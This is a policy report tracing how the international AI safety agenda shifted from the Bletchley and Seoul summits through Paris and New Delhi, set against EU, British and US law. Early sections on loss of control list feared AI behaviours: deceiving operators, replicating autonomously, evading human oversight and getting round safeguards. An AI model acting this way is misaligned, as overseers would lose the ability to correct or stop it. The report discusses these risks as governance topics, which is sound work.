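# How political change outside the United States reshaped the international AI safety agenda, 2023 to 2026

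## What governments had agreed on AI safety by mid-2024

The international AI safety agenda is a set of aims that governments took up in 2023 and 2024 for managing severe risks from the most advanced artificial intelligence. It took shape at summits at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024, while the European Union was finishing its own AI law. British voters then removed the government that had convened the first summit, the EU turned to simplifying its rules, and the hosts of the next summits, in Paris and New Delhi, put more weight on investment, adoption and access. Some observers see these changes as a retreat from safety, and others as a correction to an agenda that was too narrow from the start. Both readings depend on how much governments had agreed in the first place, which was less than the summit announcements suggested.

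### Frontier AI, loss of control and safety institutes

Most of the agenda concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can write, translate, program and answer questions, whereas older systems did one job. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This threshold rises as models improve. It also excludes most of the AI that people meet in daily life, such as credit scoring or the software that sorts job applications. The declaration does include specialised systems with comparably harmful capabilities, but the commitments that companies made at Seoul six months later cover only general-purpose systems.

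Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) attributed to "some experts" the worry that, as systems become more autonomous and goal-directed, their human overseers may lose the ability to constrain them. Officials proposed to test for warning signs such as the ability to deceive operators, replicate autonomously and adapt to human attempts to intervene. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, conceded that the existence of some of the risks was "contentious and polarising". Misuse is a separate danger, in which a person uses a model to cause harm, such as a criminal mounting a cyberattack or making a chemical weapon. Governments addressed both dangers at the summits.

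An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain opened the first, known as AISI, in November 2023. It grew out of a taskforce to which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had given £100 million earlier that year, initially to build national AI capability. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, describe how Sunak turned the taskforce towards safety in the months after he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Officials argued for a public body on the grounds that companies were doing most of the testing themselves, outsiders could not verify the results, and some tests require sensitive national security knowledge that only governments hold. AISI was not a regulator and had no power to compel anyone. It took no responsibility for release decisions and did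 not certify models as safe.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Sunak's first difficulty was whether to invite China. Ritchie and colleagues recount that hawks in his party opposed an invitation, while his own team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. China sent a delegation. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria. The declaration was the first joint text on the risks of AI that all the leading AI nations had endorsed.

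The governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They were more guarded about control, referring to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means how well what a system pursues matches what people want from it. They said developers of frontier models had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

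The commitments that followed were modest. Countries resolved to identify shared risks, to build a common scientific understanding of them, and to develop "respective risk-based policies", while accepting that these might differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks. They set no deadline and no limit on any model. Much of the text covered other matters, including bias, privacy, human rights and help for developing countries. The argument over whether the agenda was too narrow also dates from the summit. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) recorded "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised", with some participants suggesting that AI's wider social effects might be an urgent threat to democracy and equality.

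Every country present also welcomed a plan for a shared scientific report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the writing group, advised by a panel of representatives from the participating countries. The report was to summarise existing research without recommending policies, which probably made it easier for so many governments to accept.

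Fewer governments backed testing. On the second day Sunak met the leaders of nine other countries and the EU, without China, together with developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's record of that session, governments recognised their "increasing role" in seeing that someone other than the developer evaluates frontier models before and after release. They planned to invest in public testing "depending on their circumstances". The chair's summary of the whole summit describes the same outcome more strongly, as an agreement to "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". However, no government gained a right of access to a model, and developers were slow to provide access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that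 three of the four developers that had agreed to open their systems to AISI before release had yet to do so.

Participants discussed stronger measures but put them off. Several thought that voluntary commitments would need a legal footing "in due course". One proposal was that in certain circumstances governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. Another was that governments should test models during training as well as afterwards. The UK government listed all of these as topics for future sessions.

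### Seoul, May 2024

Britain and South Korea co-chaired the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced a leaders' declaration, a ministers' statement and a set of company commitments, each with a different group of signatories.

The leaders who agreed the Seoul Declaration represented the same ten countries, plus the EU, that had backed testing at Bletchley. Their declaration, published by the Australian Government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". The summits' agenda had therefore begun to widen beyond safety while Sunak was still in office and co-chairing them. On safety, the leaders supported creating more AI safety institutes and, in an annex, declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" among key partners. By January 2025 that network had ten members,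 according to Dennis, Clifford and colleagues in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went into more detail the next day. They agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to "non-state actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model able or inclined to "evade human oversight", whether by getting round its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or replicating itself without human permission. Governments at Bletchley had been vaguer about loss of control.

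The ministers also promised to work on risk thresholds, which are levels of risk or capability above which a developer should not build or release a model without further safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of a limit on risk: a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold instead names something a model can do, on the assumption that any model able to do it is too dangerous without further safeguards. Koessler and her co-authors consider limits on risk more principled because they directly specify how much danger is too much, but such limits are harder to check because somebody has to estimate the probabilities.

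In the statement, ministers planned to identify the point at which risks would be severe without mitigation and to define the capabilities that could cause them, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this as an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds". The ministers had not promised that the thresholds would be shared, and they had not settled what should happen to a model that crossed one.

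Chinese officials attended in person and joined the ministers' discussion of safety, but China is on neither list of signatories. Dennis and colleagues took this as a sign of how hard it would be to keep Beijing committed to the summit series. The ministers' list also omits Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and includes Mexico and New Zealand, which had not.

The most specific promises at Seoul came from companies. Sixteen agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, France's Mistral, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI, the only Chinese signatory. Each promised to publish, in time for the French summit, a safety framework explaining how it would measure and manage severe risks. In the full text, held in the policy database AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments,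 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agree to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they chose them. They also commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds.

Read literally, that is a promise to stop, and it went further than anything governments had accepted for themselves. But the conditions are loose. The companies call their commitments "voluntary". Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", so a company that sets them high will seldom reach them. Companies may change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why, and they may withhold details that are too commercially sensitive. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on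 Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that voluntary commitments in general carry no penalties, that often nobody monitors compliance, and that a company can get credit for a promise while changing nothing. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Bengio welcomed the commitments as an important step but added that they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

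### The law in Europe, the United States and Britain

By then the European Union had such measures on the way. Its AI Act contains two sets of rules that are easy to confuse, and much of the later dispute over European policy depends on the difference between them.

The rules on high-risk AI systems apply to systems that serve a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring or credit, or form part of a regulated product such as a medical device, regardless of how powerful the underlying model is. They can therefore cover a simple program that ranks job applicants, but may not cover the world's most capable model if nobody puts it to a listed use.

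The rules on general-purpose models apply to the model itself, however it is used. All providers have some documentation duties. Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, must also evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to Ritchie and colleagues, only a handful of models had reached that level when the figure was first proposed. The general-purpose rules are the ones that correspond to the concerns of Bletchley and Seoul, and they were added late. The European Parliament wrote general-purpose systems into the draft in June 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and the systemic-risk category followed.

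Legislators set the EU AI Act to apply in stages. The original dates below come from Article 113 of the Act, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, and from the Belgian regulator BIPT's *Application of the AI Act*. The later deadline for older general-purpose models comes from White & Case's *EU AI Act enforcement timeline* (2024).

| Original date | What would start to apply |
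|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; duties on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products; enforcement for general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 |

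In mid-2024, the EU had a binding law for frontier developers, but their duties would not begin for another year, and they could not be fined for two years. The EU has since moved the dates for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, whose changes the law firm Cuatrecasas summarises in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The United States had a narrower obligation in force, under an executive order that a president could revoke at any time. President Joe Biden issued the order as the Bletchley summit approached. It required American developers of systems more advanced than any that existed at the time to report their training runs and safety tests to the government.

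Britain, which had done more than any other country to assemble the agenda, had no law for frontier developers and did not want one yet. Sunak had complained in October 2023 that only the companies making frontier models were testing them, and that they should not be "marking their own homework". In the same speech he said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". His government explained its reasoning in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (February 2024). Ministers expected that all jurisdictions "will, in time, want to place targeted mandatory interventions" on the most capable general-purpose systems. They accepted that regulators responsible for a single sector could miss the risks of a model used in every sector, and that commercial incentives might not always match the public good. They suggested that a law would cover a small number of developers, identified by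 a mixture of computing power and performance on tests of dangerous capabilities.

But they would legislate only "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do", which was a demanding test. Ministers would have to find that voluntary measures were not working across all the relevant companies and that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk, and be confident that new rules would reduce risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition. They argued that rules made too early might miss the real dangers or quickly go out of date. That argument had some merit, given how little anyone could measure at the time, but the test also meant that the government could agree with the principle of binding law for years without drafting a bill. Peter Kyle, Labour's shadow technology minister, had already attacked Sunak for warning the public about grave risks and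 then declining to act on them, and Labour went into the July 2024 election promising binding rules.

### Six goals and who had accepted them

Together, these texts and policies contain six goals, which this report calls the 2023–24 safety agenda. No single document sets out all six, and no government agreed to them as a package.

| Goal | Who had accepted it by mid-2024 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
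| Recognising severe risks | 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley, including the US and China; 27 countries and the EU in more detail at Seoul, without China | No |
| A shared scientific report | All countries present at Bletchley, including China | No |
| Government testing of models | Ten countries, the EU and leading developers; not China | No; access depended on the companies |
| Company safety frameworks | Sixteen companies; the leaders at Seoul took note | No |
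| Risk thresholds agreed by states | 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on proposals; nobody had agreed a threshold | No |
| Binding law for frontier developers | The EU by statute; the US for reporting only, by executive order; Britain in principle, at some later time | Yes in the EU, with duties from August 2025; yes in the US while the order stood |

The first two goals were close to settled, in that every major AI power had endorsed them and meeting them took little effort. Testing and company frameworks had institutions or named companies behind them, but both relied on voluntary cooperation. States had agreed to work on thresholds but had not decided what those thresholds should be. Binding law had the least agreement of the six. Europe had legislated, Britain was waiting, and a new American president could revoke the US rule.

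Researchers differ on how much the lack of legal force matters. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) classes the summit texts as "voluntary outcomes" but credits the summits with helping to build a global consensus. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger case for the summits, arguing that they gave more influence to safety teams inside AI companies and that the commitments gave the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models something to build on. Bengio is a co-author, so this is partly an insider's view, but the mechanism is plausible because a company that has already published a safety framework has less reason to fight a law that requires one. The mechanism works only if governments keep asking for such frameworks. Dennis and colleagues, writing just before the Paris summit, thought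 that locking in the existing promises might matter more than strengthening them, which suggests the promises were not yet secure.

### Later events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July 2024 | Labour wins the British general election |
| 17 July 2024 | The new government uses the King's Speech to announce plans for legislation on the most powerful AI models |
| 23 October 2024 | New Zealand joins the Bletchley Declaration |
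| 20 January 2025 | President Donald Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris |
| February 2025 | Britain renames AISI the AI Security Institute |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models begin to apply |
| November 2025 | The European Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI |
| February 2026 | India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi |
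| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes the Digital Omnibus, which moves the duties for high-risk systems in listed areas to 2 December 2027 |
| December 2026 | A new British prime minister is seeking an international agreement on AI safety |

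## The case that governments retreated from AI safety

The view that governments had retreated from AI safety took shape within days of the Paris summit in February 2025. France had replaced "safety" in Britain's original summit title with "action" and widened the programme to include jobs, culture and public-interest AI. Many people who had followed the earlier summits closely believed that governments had abandoned their work on AI safety before it was finished.

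Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, made the core of this case in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), a commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. At the summit, he wrote, "discussions of risk were not so much deprioritised as excised." Groups that wanted to present work on emerging threats or company safety frameworks hastily organised their own sessions in hotels around Paris. Governments had backed a shared scientific report, the International AI Safety Report, at Bletchley, and the Paris organisers relegated discussion of it to a back room. Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he and others had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing.

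Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet gave this worry a name in another commentary, RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025). The phrase recalls the "AI winters" of earlier decades, when interest in AI research and funding for it fell sharply. Campos and Touzet feared the same would happen to safety work while the technology kept advancing. They called Paris a setback but did not think the winter had arrived. They saw technical progress at the side events, promising drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and continued British government funding for safety work.

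Others judged the summit more harshly. The forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that it "didn't do the one thing it was supposed to do". In *The Paris Summit*, Torchio and Tasin (2025) of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, found "no substantial commitments to AI safety" in the final declaration and saw a "troubling crisis of multilateralism". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had read a leaked draft, called its silence on catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", as quoted in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the scientific report, said in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that leaders needed to take the risks much more seriously and that the summit had "missed this opportunity".

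Critics commonly called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", but they did not all want the same thing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted more attention to security risks and wanted democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries. The second aim is hard to reconcile with the cooperation with China that Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted. *The Paris AI Summit*, by the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, uses the phrase in its full title but welcomes the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric. In *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025), David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute complained that the summit had neglected existing harms and poorer countries' access to computing power. Disappointment with Paris was therefore much more common than the belief that governments had retreated from severe risks.

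The critics also disagreed about the American and British refusals to sign the final statement. Torchio and Tasin saw the refusals as signs of both the crisis of multilateralism and a stark change in how governments talked about AI safety. But Wildeford was glad that Britain and the United States had refused, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

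### The argument in steps

None of these authors sets the case out formally, but taken together their commentaries make an argument with four steps:

1. AI was becoming more capable quickly, and its dangers were growing with it.
2. The summits were the only forum where the United States, China and the leading companies discussed severe risks together.
3. At Paris, governments stopped using that forum to ask for safety measures.
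4. No other body took up the task.

On capabilities, Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed to three months of striking results on tests of mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, and to the hundreds of billions of dollars going into American data centres. He also cited the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person, within about five years. They were raising money on that prospect. Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded that their forecasts were unproven, but thought it reckless to assume they were wrong. Later evidence supports him on the trend. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations scientific panel reported in July 2026 that the capacity of AI agents on software tasks was doubling every four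 to seven months while reliable methods of control lagged.

The claim about the forum comes mainly from Dennis and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. In their account, China does not accept the G7 or the OECD as legitimate places to govern AI, because Western countries lead them. The UN includes China but is poorly suited to negotiating detailed technical agreements between major powers. That left the summits, which the companies also attended and where China considered itself a founding member. The claim is sound on attendance but weaker on commitments, since China had already declined to join the governments' statements at Seoul.

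The third step has the best support. At Seoul, ministers aimed to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for consideration before the French summit. The summit's draft statement, which Transformer published a week early in *Leaked*, neither mentioned thresholds nor included a plan for developing them. *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) reports that an earlier draft promised to monitor progress on the companies' voluntary commitments, while the final text only noted that the commitments existed. The pattern continued a year later at New Delhi, where AI developers signed new commitments to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing across languages. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American policy institute IAPS, calls these commitments "a retreat" from the Seoul promises on severe risks.

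In early 2025, Wildeford's fourth step was closer to a rhetorical question, "Who else is supposed to do this?" He argued that companies could not do it and that individual governments faced a collective action problem, in which each would benefit if all were careful but feared losing ground by being careful alone.

Tanner and colleagues describe international bodies that had taken up AI safety by the summer of 2026, but none of these had brought Washington and Beijing together to ask frontier developers for specific safeguards. G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of AI companies at Évian in June, but China is not in the G7. In July the UN brought all 193 member states to Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but the dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, and the UN's scientific panel deliberately made no policy recommendations. Also in July, 29 countries signed an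 agreement to set up a Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, which had attracted no Western members.

Those who argue that governments retreated also disagree about how much the summits mattered. Torchio and Tasin thought the series remained the best hope for international coordination. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it would be a mistake to steer the Indian summit back towards Bletchley's goals, because mixing extreme risks with inclusion and growth would water down all of them. He preferred separate channels for safety and security, starting with the American and British institutes. If he is right, losing the summits did less damage than the four steps imply, provided someone builds those channels.

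### What the critics had wanted from Paris

Dennis and colleagues published their criteria in January 2025, which makes them a fairer test than complaints written afterwards. They wanted a secure future for the summit series, with a defined scope (they suggested the safety of advanced AI), a regular timetable and an open way of choosing hosts. They also wanted senior American and Chinese participation, ideally with companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance joining the Seoul commitments. Finally, they wanted visible progress on existing promises, with companies reporting on their safety frameworks, governments renewing the scientific report, and the safety institutes presenting results from joint testing.

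The list was modest. The paper acknowledged that a wider agenda could bring in emerging AI powers such as India, and warned that demanding too much during a change of American president might drive participants away.

The Paris summit did reasonably well on continuity, at least in that India hosted the next summit and hosts had been named through 2028 by July 2026. But in an update that month, Velasco and colleagues found that the series still depended on informal structures and on agendas set by each host. The result on participation was mixed. China returned, but the American vice president, JD Vance, said at the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety.

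The summit did worst on existing promises, which should have been the easiest part. Several companies had published frameworks in the preceding weeks and the scientific report was finished, so the hosts only had to give them time on the main programme. Campos and Touzet report that the programme excluded any follow-up from the companies.

### Why lost time mattered

Amodei expected AI systems to resemble "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Transformer wrote that the first AGI systems were "perhaps two years" away, which meant early 2027. If these forecasts are right, governments have very few summits left at which to reach agreement before such systems arrive. Someone who expects the same capabilities in 2045 has much less reason to worry about losing a year. Much of the disagreement over the Paris summit comes from this difference in forecasts.

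The longer gap between summits after Paris made the loss larger. Seoul came six months after Bletchley, and Paris came about nine months after Seoul. Dennis and colleagues thought that a gap of six to nine months suited the pace of the technology, but the next summit after Paris was a year away. If the UN panel's doubling times held that year, the capacity of AI agents on software tasks grew between threefold and eightfold before leaders met again. Governments could not quickly build a replacement either, since Dennis and colleagues credited the summit series with potentially saving years compared with setting up an institution in the usual way.

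Mowshowitz, a blogger who took the bleakest view of Paris, gives another reason. He thinks voluntary commitments can work if there are few companies, they are willing to cooperate, outsiders can see what they are doing, and governments can step in before things get out of hand. In February 2025, he thought only the first condition roughly held. If no government is ready to intervene, there is no remedy when a company breaks its promise, and delay becomes more dangerous as the models improve.

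### Attention, commitments and risk

Writers on this subject tend to conflate the claims that attention to safety fell, that commitments weakened, and that risk rose. The evidence for each claim is quite different.

AI safety lost the attention of heads of government more than that of specialists. Few people dispute that it received less attention on the summits' main stages. Hersey judged that safety and regulation had become "fringe topics at best" in Paris, and Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, wrote that the New Delhi summit continued the move towards innovation and national champions. But they also noticed that side events such as AI Safety Connect had become more formal gathering places for people working on ethics and safety.

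The record on commitments is mixed. Governments stopped following up, and the promises companies made at New Delhi were weaker than those they made at Seoul, but companies kept publishing the frameworks they had promised at Seoul. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with published or announced frameworks by November of that year, more than half of them announced in 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty companies that had signed by then had published nothing, including all three Chinese signatories. Wildeford had already noted that Mistral, which the French government was promoting, had missed the Paris deadline and that nobody seemed to care.

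AI could be dangerous even if governments had kept every promise. Besides the UN panel's findings, the evidence for this includes Russell's warning to a conference in February 2026 that AI systems' behaviour and test results were throwing up "flashing warning signals", as The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026) reports. None of this shows that the change at the summits made AI more dangerous. Campos and Touzet come closest to arguing that it did, since they expected an international investment race to heighten the risks, and President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to promote €109 billion of investment in France. But the investments they list also include OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project, which did not result from the summit. Nobody has established how much safer AI would be if the summit had gone as they hoped.

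### Were the promises worth anything?

A sceptic can accept most of this and still argue that little was lost, if the earlier promises had no great effect. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argues that the "limited, non-binding, principles-based efforts" made so far are small compared with the speed of the technology, and that smaller meetings of experts or regional groups are more likely to produce solutions. Some of those who say governments retreated partly agree. Mowshowitz called the Bletchley Declaration "the usual diplomatic drek", and Transformer wrote after Paris that the age of non-binding commitments must end.

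The usual reply is that the summits created expectations and institutions, whatever the legal status of the texts. Velasco and colleagues stress the regular schedule, which gave a company that promised something for the next summit a date to meet. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI all produced frameworks in the run-up to Paris, which partly supports this argument. A civil society tracker cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) judged that six companies had fully met the Seoul commitments by the deadline, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Because the commitments carried no penalty, a sceptic would have expected less compliance.

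*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, including Campos, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and the commitments were often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. But according to the study, new legislation increasingly builds these frameworks into reporting requirements, so a weak voluntary framework can become the basis for a legal duty.

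That is the better defence of the early summits, and it changes what people who say governments retreated have to show. The existing promises were thin, so what was lost at Paris was mostly the chance to take a next step. Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued after Bletchley that later summits should move towards binding commitments. It is doubtful that governments would have done so, since Dennis and colleagues thought more ambitious commitments might not be politically feasible at the time.

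### What would show the view wrong

An agreement elsewhere on risk thresholds or model testing that included both the United States and China would most directly refute the claim that governments retreated. The meetings of summer 2026 had produced no such agreement.

Strong national measures would also count against the claim that governments retreated, because they would show that governments were still pursuing safety, but at home instead of through international forums. The United States offers some evidence of this. Tanner and colleagues report that its government testing centre signed agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June President Trump signed an order under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Participation is voluntary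 and the order does not say what the government should test for, but an administration that had given up on severe risks would be unlikely to have issued it.

Company behaviour is another test. If companies made their safety frameworks more specific after February 2025 where no law required it, pressure from the summits mattered less than critics of the retreat believe. Repeating the Stelling assessment on later versions of the frameworks would help to settle this.

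Wildeford himself expected the mood to shift again. If governments return to the Seoul promises while there is still time to act on them, "interruption" would be a better word than "retreat". The harm done by the interruption would then depend on whether methods for controlling AI had kept up with its capabilities during it, and in July 2026 the UN's panel reported that they had not.

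## The case that the earlier agenda needed correcting

Many of the people who welcomed the new agenda had disliked the old one from the start. The French and Indian hosts wanted to include more countries and cover more subjects. Officials in Brussels feared that Europe was regulating an industry it had failed to build. Researchers and campaigners wanted governments to address the harms AI was already causing and the power of the companies behind it. Nearly all of them accepted that severe risks deserved some work, but they wanted quite different replacements for the Bletchley agenda, and some ended up opposing each other.

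### Too few guests and too few risks

Britain limited the Bletchley summit to 100 people representing about 30 countries, according to CSIS. A defender of the summit, writing in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, accepted that concerns about great powers and very rich companies dominating it were legitimate. Within days of the summit, the French think tank IRIS objected in *Bletchley Park AI Summit* (2023) that the organisers had concentrated on the most extreme risks, such as models escaping human control, when the more general problem of making models reliable also needed attention.

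The French Artificial Intelligence Commission, a government-appointed panel, turned these complaints into a programme in its report *AI* (2024). President Macron also chose its co-chair, Anne Bouverot, to organise the French summit. The commission called existential risk hypothetical and wrote that this risk "cannot constitute the alpha and omega of our approach to AI". It still wanted France to be able to test the most advanced models and spot new dangers early. But citing a RAND study, it judged that generative AI made biological weapons no easier to produce than an online search did. It was more concerned that a handful of countries and companies would control the technology.

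They also suspected American motives. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, describes how the panel treated talk of catastrophe as a way to justify barriers that would protect the dominant firms, most of them American. For example, the panel saw a US rule requiring American computing providers to report foreigners who train powerful models on their machines as an attempt to slow down foreign competitors and make economic espionage easier. Pouget notes that the panel was unimpressed by the reporting duties the US government had also placed on American companies.

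Bouverot's panel instead wanted a treaty to create a World AI Organization. Half its members would represent governments and intergovernmental bodies, and the other half would come from research, non-profit groups, companies and local territories. The organization would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them, and would assess the science as the UN's climate panel does. A separate fund of about €500 million a year would pay for open AI services and independent research. Under a scheme called "1% AI", anyone investing heavily in computing power would set aside one per cent of it for developing countries.

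On paper, the French alternative was stricter than Bletchley, where governments had set no binding standards. It gave severe risks a lower priority but would have created an institution able to deal with them. The Paris summit delivered only the easier part of the plan, a public-interest foundation called Current AI, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*. The actions that CSIS lists from the final statement include neither a world organisation nor binding standards. Supporters were still satisfied. A commentary published by eTrade for all called the move from "speculative long-term risks" to jobs, innovation and the public good "a leap forward".

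Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary contains the best reply to the charge that Bletchley was too narrow. He argued that it complemented work on a much wider set of issues at the United Nations, the OECD, the G20 and elsewhere. The French panel counted at least fifty international initiatives on AI, but said that none was binding or had the resources to govern AI effectively. That was fair, but it is a reason to strengthen one of those initiatives and a poor reason to widen the one forum that had specialised in severe risks. The French also invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries to the wider summit, and CSIS thought this made consensus much harder to reach.

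Pouget sympathized with the French position but raised a different difficulty. France had nearly caused the AI Act to fail by trying to weaken its rules on powerful models, and it had a national champion in Mistral, so other countries could reasonably wonder whether "openness" meant protecting French firms. He thought France could not simply deny the existing account of severe risks and needed its own answer to them.

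### India's case for access

India opened its summit much more widely than France had. About 300,000 people attended in New Delhi, which S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's technology ministry, described as a deliberate effort to democratise the event. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes much of the world as wanting to share in AI and fearing that high costs, regulation or products designed for other people will shut it out. India's answer is to build AI into its public digital services and make it work in 22 languages, without trying to produce every chip and model at home.

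This is a strong argument about fairness. A farmer who cannot use a model in her own language gains nothing from it, however carefully someone has tested it for dangerous capabilities. The argument is compatible with work on severe risks, and the Indian hosts did not reject that work. Yoshua Bengio presented the latest International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, and several groups held discussions on testing. But the Brookings observers found the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", and the hosts did not ask developers for anything comparable to the Seoul commitments.

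Wider access to AI may also make countries more dependent on foreign suppliers. American officials used the summit to offer other countries "sovereign" AI built on American chips, cloud services and models. The Brookings researchers think most countries cannot become fully self-sufficient, and they recommend spreading the dependence among several suppliers. If they are right, poorer countries have their own interest in the safety of frontier models, because they will be running public services on systems they did not build and cannot easily inspect.

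Access and safety could in principle go together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would promote research and share the benefits of AI while monitoring safeguards, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. But it would potentially back the agency with an agreement barring exports of advanced chips to any country without a certified system of regulation. This would confirm the fears of governments that already fear exclusion, and it shows why people in Delhi or Nairobi can hear "safety first" as a polite way of keeping them out.

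### Draghi and the cost of overlapping rules

Another argument concerned competitiveness, and the summits hardly featured in it. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, wrote *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024) at the request of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. He argued that Europe had missed the digital revolution and was about to miss the next one, partly because of regulation. Many EU laws prescribe how companies must behave to avert risks that may never materialise, and only large firms, often from outside Europe, can afford to comply. "We are killing our companies," he said of Europe's privacy and AI laws, as quoted in ANSA's *AI opens window of opportunities for EU* (2024).

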